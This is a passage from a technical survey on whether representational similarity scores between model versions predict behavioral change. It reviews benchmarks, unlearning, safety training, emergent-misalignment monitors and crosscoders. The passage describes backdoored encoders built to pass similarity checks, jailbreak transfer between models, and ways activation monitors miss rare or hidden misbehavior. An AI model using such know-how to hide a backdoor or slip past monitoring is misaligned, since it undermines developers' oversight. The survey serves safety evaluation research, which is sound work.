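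Ding and colleagues set out the basic procedure in 2021. It uses a set of representations from different models or layers, and a function f that assigns each representation a number, such as accuracy on a test. It also uses a distance d between representations, such as Procrustes distance or 1 minus CKA.

1. Choose a reference representation A, usually the one with the highest accuracy.
2. For every other representation B, compute the behavioral gap |f(A) − f(B)| and the distance d(A, B).
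3. Rank the representations by gap and again by distance, and correlate the two rankings.

With n representations and no ties, the Spearman rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σδᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where δᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of representation i. A value of 1 means that the two orders match exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Suppose the reference model has an accuracy of 90% and four others have 88%, 85%, 80% and 60%, so the gaps are 2, 5, 10 and 30 points. If their representational distances from the reference model are 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.40, the distances rank the second and third models in the wrong order, and Spearman's ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Raising the last model's accuracy from 60% to 79% would leave ρ at 0.8, because its gap would still be the largest. A developer therefore can't infer from a high rank correlation how large a behavioral gap to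 expect at a distance of 0.40.

A gap in accuracy is also a crude measure of behavior. Two models that are each right on 80% of inputs have no gap, yet they could disagree on as many as 40% of the inputs. Ding and colleagues chose the most accurate model as the reference partly because weak models can make quite different mistakes.

### Four benchmarks from 2021

Ding and colleagues applied the procedure to BERT language models and to small image classifiers. The table gives their Spearman correlations. They could not compute PWCCA for the image networks because there were too few inputs for the number of units.

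| What varied | Behavior measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT layer and pretraining seed | Probe accuracy, matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT layer and pretraining seed | Probe accuracy, film-review sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Probe accuracy, film-review sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
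| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on an antonym stress test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on a numerical stress test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Image network layer and seed | Probe accuracy, 100 object classes | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Image network layer and seed | Probe accuracy, house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Image network seed | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

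The highest correlations come from the easiest comparison. Ding and colleagues used all 12 layers from each of ten BERT models, and a probe's accuracy depended strongly on the layer but only weakly on the seed. A measure could therefore do well just by distinguishing early layers from late ones. That ability doesn't help a developer who compares layer 20 of one version with layer 20 of the next, because both layers are at the same depth.

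The most encouraging result for behavioral continuity comes from the misleading sentence pairs, which test whether a model treats one sentence as implying another just because the two share words. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". Ding and colleagues used 100 BERT models that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, changing only the random seed. The models performed similarly on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

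The activations came only from ordinary sentences, yet the distances between them carried some information about behavior on unusual inputs. PWCCA did best at most layers and CKA did worst, so PWCCA's sensitivity to random seeds was an advantage here. But a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the ranks, even though the behavior varied widely.

The near-zero correlations matter more for safety. Networks that differ only in their seeds tend to make highly correlated predictions on ordinary data, yet these models differed in accuracy on numerical reasoning or corrupted images. Distances measured on ordinary data barely predicted which models differed most. A developer faces much the same problem when comparing two versions on everyday prompts to learn how they differ in unusual situations.

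Ding and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that accuracy varied less on these tests than on the misleading sentence pairs. The other is that the scores may have been less reliable when pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied together. The second explanation cannot apply to the image networks, which were trained in only one stage. If the first is right, the scores can detect a very large hidden difference in behavior but miss a moderate one.

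### A broader benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. The benchmark, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, has six tests with different ground truths.

Two of the tests use the models' predictions. For each dataset, the researchers train ten models that differ only in their random seeds, which gives 45 pairs. They correlate each pair's representational similarity first with its gap in accuracy, then with differences in individual predictions. Jensen-Shannon divergence, one measure of those differences, compares the probabilities that two models assign to every possible answer, so it can distinguish models that are equally accurate but make different mistakes.

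Three other tests compare groups of models that were deliberately trained differently. The groups differ in how much their training labels were randomized, how reliably shortcuts in the data led to the answer, or how heavily the data was altered to make the models robust. A good measure should rate models in the same group as more similar than models in different groups. The last test checks whether a measure rates nearby layers of one network as more similar than distant layers.

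The table shows the results for BERT models trained to classify film reviews. The columns for accuracy, predictions and layer order contain rank correlations. The others show how well a score separates the groups, where 1 is perfect separation. Higher values are better in every column.

| Measure | Accuracy gap | Prediction difference | Random labels | Shortcuts | Altered data | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
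| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes, normalized | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Neighbor overlap | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

PWCCA ordered the layers perfectly, but the pairs of models it rated as more similar tended to differ more in their outputs. Most of the other measures in the table tracked differences in individual predictions moderately well, but none tracked gaps in accuracy more than weakly.

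The shortcut test is the most relevant to safety because two models can give the same answers on ordinary data while relying on different cues. On one image network, CKA and Procrustes separated the groups perfectly. On BERT they scored only 0.38 and 0.43, and none of the 24 measures exceeded 0.64. The comparison inputs contained shortcuts, assigned at random, so the measures had a difference to detect.

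No measure was best overall. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, while Procrustes stayed in the top half in every domain. Small choices in the calculation also changed the results. In the BERT test with random labels, Procrustes scored 0.49 on activations normalized for overall size and 0.86 on activations that kept their original size. Normalization had hidden much of the difference between models that had memorized random labels and models that had learned real ones.

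The benchmark's language models included the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, but the researchers had fine-tuned all of them as classifiers and compared only the last hidden layer. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which reuses the benchmark to test a new measure, explains that this layer feeds directly into the classifier and so stays close to the model's observed behavior. Correlations of about 0.5 therefore come from the layer where activations and outputs should be most closely connected.

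### Stronger correlations among vision models

*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni et al., 2024) found closer agreement with behavior. The study compared 19 vision models on 20 image datasets, using eight representational measures and nine behavioral ones, including how often two models were right or wrong on the same images and how similarly they confused classes. For each dataset, it correlated representational similarity with behavioral similarity across all pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for linear CKA and 0.53 for RSA, but only 0.30 for unrestricted linear prediction and 0.22 for CCA.

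Two features of the study probably helped the scores track behavior. The researchers measured "behavior" with new linear classifiers trained on each model's activations, so the similarity scores and the behavior both came from the same activations. The set also included untrained networks, which differ from trained ones in both activations and behavior. Procrustes was especially good at separating trained from untrained networks, so this easy distinction may account for part of its 0.70. Bo and colleagues say they did not fully explore finer differences, such as those due to random starting weights.

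Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, used model families as the ground truth instead of behavior. For their 35 vision models, they calculated how well each score separated the families:

d′ = (mean similarity within families − mean similarity between families) / typical spread

RSA reached a d′ of 3.95, compared with 3.59 for a measure that matches individual units, 3.03 for Procrustes and 2.02 for unrestricted linear prediction. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues obtained 3.91 for linear CKA, 1.55 for PWCCA and 1.02 for SVCCA. They raised d′ to 12.42 by combining all seven measures and strengthening the similarities that several of them supported. But this method needs a population of models, because it compares each model's nearest neighbors under the different measures.

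In Bo and colleagues' data, even the best behavioral measure separated architectures with an average d′ of 0.61, whereas the worst separated trained from untrained networks with 1.68. A score that is very good at telling architectures apart may therefore mostly reflect differences that have little effect on behavior. None of these vision studies included a language model.

### Evidence from language models

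The clearest positive evidence on a safety-relevant behavior comes from *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), which compared 380 pairs of open-weight models. No pair with high neighbor overlap on harmless prompts had only weakly shared vulnerability to adversarial prompts, though some dissimilar pairs also had strongly shared vulnerability. If a new model is highly similar to a predecessor with known weaknesses, its developer therefore has reason to expect the same weaknesses.

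Studies published in 2026 compared similarity scores with other kinds of behavior and found mixed results. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to language models from eight families. For each pair of models, they computed CKA separately for problems where the two gave the same answer and problems where they gave different answers. CKA averaged 0.906 for the same answers and 0.951 for different ones, though it should have been higher for the same answers if it tracked agreement.

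This result may be partly an artifact, because the number of problems in each group varied between pairs and small samples inflate ordinary CKA. With 200 problems and 4,096 units, even tables of random numbers would score about 0.95.

This problem affects another of Usama and Chang's comparisons less because its groups were similar in size. CKA averaged 0.897 on the 201 problems that few models solved and 0.830 on the 224 that most models solved. Neighbor overlap showed the same pattern. The direction depended on the subject, though. In mathematics, models were more similar on the easy problems (0.89) than on the hard ones (0.76).

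Layer depth made a much larger difference. Usama and Chang divided each network at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Two models can evidently encode a problem in similar ways and then process it quite differently, so averaging scores over all layers could hide the divergence. Untrained networks also scored higher with one another (0.864) than trained ones did (0.612), which suggests that much of the similarity came from architecture.

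In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured agreement about answers separately from agreement about reasons. They gave eleven language models yes-or-no questions with accompanying passages and recorded how strongly each model favored "yes". They also removed one sentence at a time and measured how much this preference changed. One model's preferences explained a median of 72% of the variation in another's, but its changes after a sentence was removed explained only 45% of the variation in the other model's changes. This fell to 17% when the researchers removed single words instead.

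Among the ten pairings of five open models, those with higher CKA at the last layer agreed more closely on the answers but less closely on which parts of the input mattered. Ten overlapping pairs are too few to establish that the second relation holds generally. The link with answers is unsurprising, because each model computes its preference for "yes" directly from the last layer's activations.

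Some of the gap between agreement on answers and agreement on reasons comes from the questions. Models that are usually right will agree on answers because each question has only one correct answer. On questions whose correct answer was "yes", Chlenski and colleagues found much closer figures, at 50% and 43%. On questions with a single correct label that both models answered correctly, agreement about reasons was higher than agreement about the strength of the preference. Still, a successor that gives the same answers for different reasons may behave differently when the wording changes, and a similarity score based only on answers would not show this risk.

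Two other studies found stronger links, but they addressed different questions. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examined how an instruction at the start of a conversation alters a model's activations and its writing. Across 17 models, the depth of the change, as measured by CKA, had a correlation of 0.76 with the variety of the resulting text. Both quantities describe one model under different prompts, so the result shows that CKA can detect changes that affect outputs, but not that it can compare two versions of a model.

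In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models play games and write together in 276 pairings, including each model with itself. Pairs with more similar representations cooperated better and produced less original writing, even after the researchers controlled for differences in size and performance. In a word-guessing game, the predicted number of correct guesses rose by 66% from the least similar pair to the most similar one. Similarity in the early layers was the best predictor. However, these outcomes depend on how two models interact, and two models can cooperate well without behaving alike.

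The least similar pair in that study was two sizes of Gemma 3, with a CKA of 0.106, so models that share a name and developer can still score low.

Two models can also score high overall while disagreeing about fine distinctions. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, modified RSA so it could give more weight to pairs of sentences that are close together in either model. Across 16 language models, the average correlation was about 0.53 for all pairs of sentences but only 0.10 for the closest ones. Part of this drop may be statistical, since correlations tend to shrink when the values cover a narrow range. When they grouped sentences by meaning instead of distance, the correlation for paraphrases of the same sentence was 0.50, about the same as for unrelated sentences. They did not measure behavior, but a refusal can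 depend on a small difference between two similar requests, and agreement about broad topics is weak evidence of how models will handle such cases.

### From many models to one version pair

These correlations can help a developer choose a measure. Procrustes and CKA have tracked behavior better than CCA in most comparisons, and neighbor overlap is worth using alongside them for language models. The correlations also mean that an unusually large distance between two versions is a good reason for further testing.

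A small distance is harder to interpret. If distance and behavioral gap have a correlation of r, and the points scatter evenly around a straight line, knowing the distance reduces the spread of likely gaps to √(1 − r²) of its original size. With Bo and colleagues' best result, r = 0.70, the spread is still 71% of the original, so many pairs of models could have similar representations but behave differently.

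The correlation is also likely to be weaker among versions of one model. A study that includes untrained networks, or models from many developers, covers a wide range of distances, while successive versions probably occupy a small part of that range. If their distances have only a fraction u of the spread in the whole study, the same straight-line relation gives a correlation of

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

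For r = 0.70 and u = 0.2, r′ is about 0.19. The calculation assumes the same relation between distance and behavior, so the correlation falls only because the distances vary less relative to the scatter around that relation. Closely related models can still show a useful correlation, as those fine-tuned from one set of BERT weights did, but the behavior of those models differed far more than a developer would expect between two releases.

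A developer could avoid extrapolating from other people's models by calculating the correlation for its own past releases. But ten releases give only nine consecutive pairs, and with nine pairs a rank correlation must reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Comparing every release with every other would give 45 pairs, but each release would appear in nine of them, so they would carry much less information than 45 independent pairs. Training many variants of one model would provide more data if the behavior is common enough to measure in each variant.

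## Rare and safety-relevant behavior in closely related versions

The behaviors that worry a safety reviewer most may be too rare to turn up in a random set of comparison inputs. If a model misbehaves on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that n randomly chosen prompts include at least one of them is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behavior appears on 1 prompt in 100,000, a set of 10,000 comparison inputs has a 9.5% chance of including at least one prompt that triggers it. A 95% chance requires about 300,000 inputs. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models on 200 inputs, which would give a 0.2% chance.

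Even a set that does contain such a prompt may not reveal the change, because the scores average over inputs. Suppose the successor represents one input in an entirely unrelated way and all the others exactly as before. If the changed row has an ordinary length, it holds about 1/n of the table's squared size, so after normalization

D²(X, Y) ≤ ‖X − Y‖² ≈ 2/n

The first step holds because the best rotation fits at least as well as no rotation. CKA changes by a similar amount, falling to about 1 − 2/n, because the altered input affects only one row and one column in the table of similarities between inputs, and these account for about 2/n of the sum of the table's squared entries. With 10,000 inputs, the squared Procrustes distance is at most about 0.0002 and CKA is about 0.9998. A single input can have a much larger effect only if its activations move extraordinarily far, like the outliers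 that Davari and colleagues studied.

Adding inputs makes the set more likely to contain the behavior, but the behavior's share of the rows stays at p. The expected change in either score is therefore about 2p, or 0.00002, however large the set. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the scores far more. Zhang and colleagues compared the language model Llama 2 with six fine-tuned descendants and got CKA scores between 0.9947 and 0.9985. Those scores fall short of 1 by 75 to 265 times the change to be detected. A measure that scores each input separately, such as neighbor overlap, would make the altered prompt stand out, but only if the set includes that prompt.

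This calculation assumes that the two versions differ only on the rare prompts. A small sample could be enough if the disposition also has a detectable effect on ordinary ones.

### Comparing outputs instead

An average over outputs can hide a rare behavior just as easily. Let P be the predecessor's distribution over possible responses and Q the successor's. A common measure of the gap is the KL divergence, the average of ln(Q/P) over the successor's responses, in units called nats. Suppose the behavior has probability p under P and q under Q, and the models otherwise distribute their responses identically. Then

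KL(Q‖P) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, this is

0.001 × ln 100 + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99999) ≈ 0.0046 − 0.0010 = 0.0036 nats

A divergence of 0.0036 nats therefore allows the behavior to become a hundred times as common. Spread over a response of 500 tokens, that is about 0.000007 nats per token. A tolerance of 0.01 nats would allow a rise to about 1 in 440. The divergence also depends on the direction of the comparison, and KL(P‖Q) for the same change is only 0.0009 nats.

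Counting works better than averaging here. In 10,000 responses, the successor would show the behavior about ten times, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1 in 20,000. But a reviewer can count a behavior only if they recognize it and it is common enough to appear in the sample.

### Choosing inputs that target the behavior

Developers can avoid the sampling problem by choosing inputs related to the behavior that concerns them instead of sampling at random. If they are worried about help with weapons, they can compare the two versions on a thousand requests about weapons. This keeps unrelated requests from diluting any difference between the versions, but developers must already know what kind of request to collect, and it also helps to know where in the network to look.

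*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* shows that the difference between harmful and harmless prompts can depend on which layer is measured. In layers 20 to 26 of its fine-tuned model, the CKA distance was 1.45 to 2.27 times as large on harmful prompts as on harmless ones. In layers 12 to 16, it was only 0.85 to 0.95 times as large. Some early layers had ratios as high as 2.21, but the distances there were below 0.035, and the paper treats these ratios as noise. A reviewer who used the right prompts but measured only layer 14 would have concluded that the model had changed no more for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

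Backdoors make targeting much harder because the relevant input contains a trigger that only the attacker knows. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for image encoders, which turn pictures into representations for other systems to use. The attacker releases an encoder designed so that its representations of ordinary images nearly match a clean encoder's, so a similarity score between the two on those images would be high. When an image contains the trigger, the encoder places it among images of a class the attacker has chosen.

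*Lie Detector* (2025) uses CKA to find backdoors and claims that higher CKA implies closer agreement in behavior across datasets. Its method first reconstructs a trigger by searching for a change to the input that makes the output strongly favor one answer. It then computes CKA between two models on inputs carrying that trigger, so CKA can reveal the backdoor only if the search succeeds. The general claim about CKA is also too strong, since Sharma and Trivedi's activation swaps left a backdoor working in a model whose activations at one layer exactly matched the clean model's.

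Chen and colleagues avoid searching for the trigger by checking each image as it arrives. Their defense passes the image through the suspect encoder and several trusted ones, and a small network scores how compatible the resulting representations are. The network learns only from clean images, by distinguishing representations of the same image from mismatched ones. They reason that independently trained encoders come to represent images in compatible ways, so strong incompatibility on one image suggests manipulation. They tested the method against more than ten kinds of attack.

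A developer could adapt this idea by running the predecessor alongside the successor and flagging requests that the two represent in unusually different ways. That would take extra computing power, and fine-tuning would cause many harmless differences. It would also monitor the successor after release, but the developer needs evidence before release.

### When the tested knowledge disappears but CKA stays high

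Even with targeted inputs, a score can miss a large change in behavior. The clearest example comes from unlearning, which is training a model to lose specified knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied several unlearning methods to language models and then tested whether brief retraining brought the knowledge back.

In one set of experiments, the model Yi-6B received 100 successive requests to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. The method was gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the chosen text. The table shows accuracy on the material to be forgotten and on material the model was supposed to keep.

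| Learning rate | Forget set: before, after, retrained | Retain set: before, after, retrained | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 78.9%, 16.8%, 80.8% | 65.5%, 14.4%, 65.2% | near 1 |
| 0.000005 | 78.9%, 9.1%, 80.0% | 65.5%, 6.2%, 65.0% | near 1 |
| 0.00003 | 78.9%, 0.0%, 2.1% | 65.5%, 0.0%, 1.8% | persistently low |

At the middle learning rate, the model also went from solving 39.6% of a set of school mathematics problems to none. Xu and colleagues computed CKA on the texts the model was meant to forget, so the high scores cannot be due to measuring on unrelated texts. After a single unlearning request, forget-set accuracy fell to between 58% and 65%, depending on the learning rate, and CKA again stayed close to 1.

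Their explanation is that small changes to the weights, particularly near the output, can greatly alter the probabilities of the answers while leaving the earlier representations largely intact. This fits the retraining results, where high CKA correctly indicated that the knowledge was still easy to recover, although the model no longer displayed it. In a run with a learning rate between the middle and highest ones, accuracy fell from 78.9% to zero, and retraining on a tenth of the forgotten material restored it to 67.3%. Without retraining, accuracy stayed at 0.03% or less whether they reworded the inputs, used a jailbreak prompt, gave five examples, or compressed the weights.

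High similarity may therefore give a safety reviewer better evidence about a model's capabilities than about its behavior. If a developer has trained a dangerous skill out of the successor and CKA is still near 1, the skill may return after a little further training. However, the unlearned models are an extreme case, because their accuracy also collapsed on the material they were supposed to keep, so routine tests would have revealed the damage.

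Xu and colleagues also measured how far the average activation moved along the original model's two leading principal components. CKA misses this shift because it centers the activations. Averaged over layers, the distance was 9.6 and 11.5 at the two lower learning rates and 133 at the highest, which separated the recoverable models from the ruined one before any retraining. But the raw distance is hard to interpret across models. Under gradient ascent at the lowest learning rate, Llama-3-8B-Instruct moved by only 1.8 and its accuracy fell to 0.1%, while Qwen3-14B moved by 25.9 and still scored 75.2%.

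Models that behave alike can also have hidden differences. *DANGERLENS* (2026) creates such a pair from one starting model. Both copies receive the same safety training, but one is first trained on harmful examples. The two resist harmful requests about equally well in a standard test. To test whether the earlier exposure left one copy easier to corrupt, *DANGERLENS* trains both on the same harmful data and compares how much each one's resistance weakens. A developer comparing versions faces the same question if later training covered up something in the successor's training history.

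### Scores before and after safety training

Safety training changes behavior deliberately, so it is a useful test of whether a score tracks the size of a change. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) gave additional safety training to four mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. All four models also have shared experts that process every token. The training adjusted only the shared experts, using add-on matrices equal in size to at most 0.25% of the model's parameters.

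DeepSeek's compliance with harmful prompts fell from 61.3% to 8.5% after training, yet CKA between the versions before and after was 0.97. Qwen3.5's compliance fell only from 5.8% to 1.1%, but its CKA was lower, at 0.76 to 0.78. A third model, GLM, had CKA scores between 0.38 and 0.66. Someone using CKA to prioritize these models for retesting would have put DeepSeek near the bottom of the list, although it had stopped complying with more than half of the harmful prompts.

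Differences in architecture may account for some of the spread, so these figures do not rule out a relation between CKA and behavior across versions of a single model. They show that a developer cannot apply a threshold from one model family to another. A rule that accepted any successor scoring above 0.95 would have accepted the new DeepSeek as a continuation of the old one. That change was an improvement, but CKA does not measure the direction of a change, so undoing the safety training would produce the same score.

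### High similarity as a sign of ancestry

CKA's insensitivity to changes in behavior is useful for identifying where a model came from. Zhang and colleagues chose CKA because they needed a fingerprint that survives modification, to detect whether someone had built a supposedly new language model from an existing one. The table gives scores from layer 18 for models related to Llama-2-7B, computed on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

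| Model | How it was made | CKA with Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | Fine-tuning on 5 million tokens | 0.9950 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Fine-tuning on 370 million tokens | 0.9985 |
| Code Llama | Fine-tuning on 500 billion tokens | 0.9947 |
| Llemma | Fine-tuning on 700 billion tokens | 0.9962 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | Pruning, before further training | 0.9368 |
| FuseLLM | Merging with two other models | 0.9996 |

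Pruning removes parts of a network to make it smaller. Across the pruning methods in the main comparison, similarity scores ranged from about 0.93 to 0.999. Merging combines several models into one, which can resemble some of its sources much more than others. FuseLLM, a merged model, scored 0.67 and 0.62 against two of its sources. Unrelated models averaged 0.24 against Llama-2-7B.

Of the fine-tuned models, Vicuna is a chat assistant, Code Llama writes programs and Llemma specializes in mathematics, yet the score hardly distinguishes them. The model with 700 billion tokens of additional training scored slightly higher than the one with 5 million. Llama 2's chat version was among a group of derived models whose corresponding layers averaged 0.993. Its developer had trained it to converse and to refuse harmful requests, which the original model does not reliably do. Sharma and Trivedi compared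 the original and chat versions without first aligning their activations, and found a difference larger than the activations themselves.

One result from the same experiments does suggest a practical use for high similarity. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on Llama-2-7B's activations to tell true answers from false ones. At layer 18, such a classifier was about 80% accurate on the activations of fine-tuned descendants but close to chance on those of unrelated models. A developer who monitors a model with such a classifier may therefore be able to keep using it on a fine-tuned successor, after checking its accuracy. But the successor may still have become less honest, since the classifier's accuracy shows only that both models distinguish true from false in a similar way.

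Later work casts doubt on whether CKA reliably shows even ancestry. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* reports a CKA score of 0.976 between two tables of random numbers, each with 200 rows and 8,192 columns. Debiasing lowers the score to 0.001. The paper then applied the fingerprinting method to the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven newer models. After debiasing, two versions of the same model averaged 0.801, and pairs the paper classed as unrelated averaged 0.646. The two groups overlapped, however, with Qwen3-1.7B's base version scoring 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version.

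Those two Qwen models come from the same developer and may share training data, so "unrelated" here means only that neither derives from the other. Other comparisons also suggested that training affects different models in similar ways. Similarity averaged 0.69 across the seven base models, compared with 0.46 for the same architectures with random weights.

A high similarity score between two versions can reflect shared weights or similar training data. A developer usually knows about both already, so the score is weaker evidence of behavioral continuity than its size suggests. Other fine-tuned copies with known behavior make a better baseline because they share the same ancestry.

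### Drift during emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad behavior makes it misbehave more broadly, lets researchers look for an internal warning sign while behavior is changing. Earlier research reported that training updates changed direction abruptly as models became misaligned. If this were to happen consistently, developers could watch for it without knowing which questions would bring out the bad behavior.

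Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, could not reproduce it consistently. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and repeated the experiment in the opposite order. The base model's weights stayed fixed, and training changed only a small set of added weights known as a LoRA adapter. To detect a turn at step t, they took the adapter's vectors v from five steps earlier and five steps later and calculated

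cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

The measure is −1 if training is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has completely reversed. It spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in later phases. The measure rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

They also found that answer length, a superficial feature of the data, could distort the behavioral results. At first, training on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched their lengths, retraining on risky advice made the model misaligned again.

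This is evidence against one proposed warning sign in one model. The cosine measures how the adapter's weights change direction during training, and Rao and colleagues did not compare the model's activations. A successor's activations could still differ recognizably from its predecessor's even if the weights never turned abruptly.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found just such a difference in activations. Before fine-tuning, they identified seven directions in each model's activations, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they contrasted activations under instructions to display it with activations under instructions to do the opposite. During fine-tuning, they measured the movement along each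 direction d:

drift = (hₖ − h₀) · d

Here h₀ and hₖ are the model's average activations over 115 neutral prompts, before training and at checkpoint k. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drifts, using runs with four datasets, and tested it on runs with three others. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if over 6% of its answers were misaligned. The table shows how well different signals identified the 217 dangerous checkpoints among 468.

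| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe ones |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along all seven directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along the main combined direction | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Overall size of the drift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Directions for harmless qualities such as humor and formality did much worse, missing 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints. The result is encouraging because a disposition to give harmful answers was detectable inside the models even though the prompts were neutral and never mentioned the traits. The case for examining models' internals depends on such dispositions being detectable on ordinary inputs.

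CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance would miss part of this trace because they center the activations before comparing them. The monitor tracks a shift in the average activation, and centering removes any part of that shift that is common to all prompts.

The size of the change also predicted misalignment poorly when its direction was ignored. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 had moved almost equally far along the main direction, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. In another experiment, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. For Llama, safe training caused 72% as much drift as dangerous training. Across the four models, the rate of misaligned answers was below 0.5% after safe training and between 7.4% and 26.4% after dangerous training.

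*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) adds to the evidence for a stable internal signature of misalignment. Earlier work found that separately fine-tuned misaligned models have similar directions associated with misalignment, and this paper reports that, at three shared locations, one model's activations can partly substitute for another's. But its method finds directions by contrasting aligned and misaligned responses, so it requires existing examples of the behavior. Crosscoders are one attempt to find changed features without specifying them in advance.

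Neither positive result shows that internal changes come before changes in behavior. In 24 runs that became dangerous, Nghiem and colleagues' monitor raised the alarm before the behavior crossed the 6% threshold in four cases, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The monitor is better suited to deciding when to run a full behavioral test than to predicting later test results.

The monitor also depends on training conditions similar to those used to calibrate it. When fine-tuning changed all the weights instead of a small adapter, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. A monitor calibrated on smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, although recalibration reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor failed when the starting model was already misaligned, which would be a serious weakness if a predecessor had an undetected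 problem. Removing both the harmful-advice and extreme-sports data from calibration raised the miss rate to 68%, so calibration has to include suitable examples of dangerous training.

Such examples would be very hard to collect for rare behavior. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor on 624 checkpoints, measuring the rate of misaligned answers at each. If a behavior occurs in 1 response in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 responses per checkpoint, or 187 million in total, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once at any given checkpoint. The developer could instead train models that show the behavior often and assume that a model that shows it rarely has moved in the same direction, but less far. The experiments with a 6% threshold did not test that assumption.

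## How crosscoders separate shared from version-specific features

A crosscoder, unlike a trait monitor, learns its directions from the two models' activations, then shows which directions matter to only one model. *SharedSAE* (2026) calls crosscoders "the standard instrument of model diffing".

Crosscoders build on sparse dictionaries. Neural networks seem to represent far more concepts than they have units by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. These directions overlap, so a single unit takes part in many concepts and is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to separate the concepts. It learns a dictionary with many more directions than the layer has units, and rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each entry, called a latent, has a direction and an activity, which is zero on most tokens. Researchers work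 out what a latent represents by reading the texts on which it is most active.

### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey and colleagues extended the sparse autoencoder so that one dictionary could describe several sets of activations at once. For a version pair, training has four steps:

1. Run both versions on the same text and record their activations at the chosen layer. Each token yields two vectors, a_P from the predecessor and a_S from the successor.
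2. Use both vectors to compute one activity fⱼ for each latent j.
3. Rebuild each version's activations from these shared activities, using a separate set of directions for each version.
4. Adjust all the weights to reduce a loss, and repeat with more text.

In symbols, the second and third steps are

fⱼ = ReLU(uⱼ · a_P + vⱼ · a_S + bⱼ)

â_P = Σⱼ fⱼpⱼ + c_P and â_S = Σⱼ fⱼsⱼ + c_S

Here uⱼ and vⱼ are learned weights, and bⱼ, c_P and c_S are learned constants. The vectors pⱼ and sⱼ are the latent's decoder directions, which give its contribution to the predecessor's and the successor's activations. The loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a sparsity penalty:

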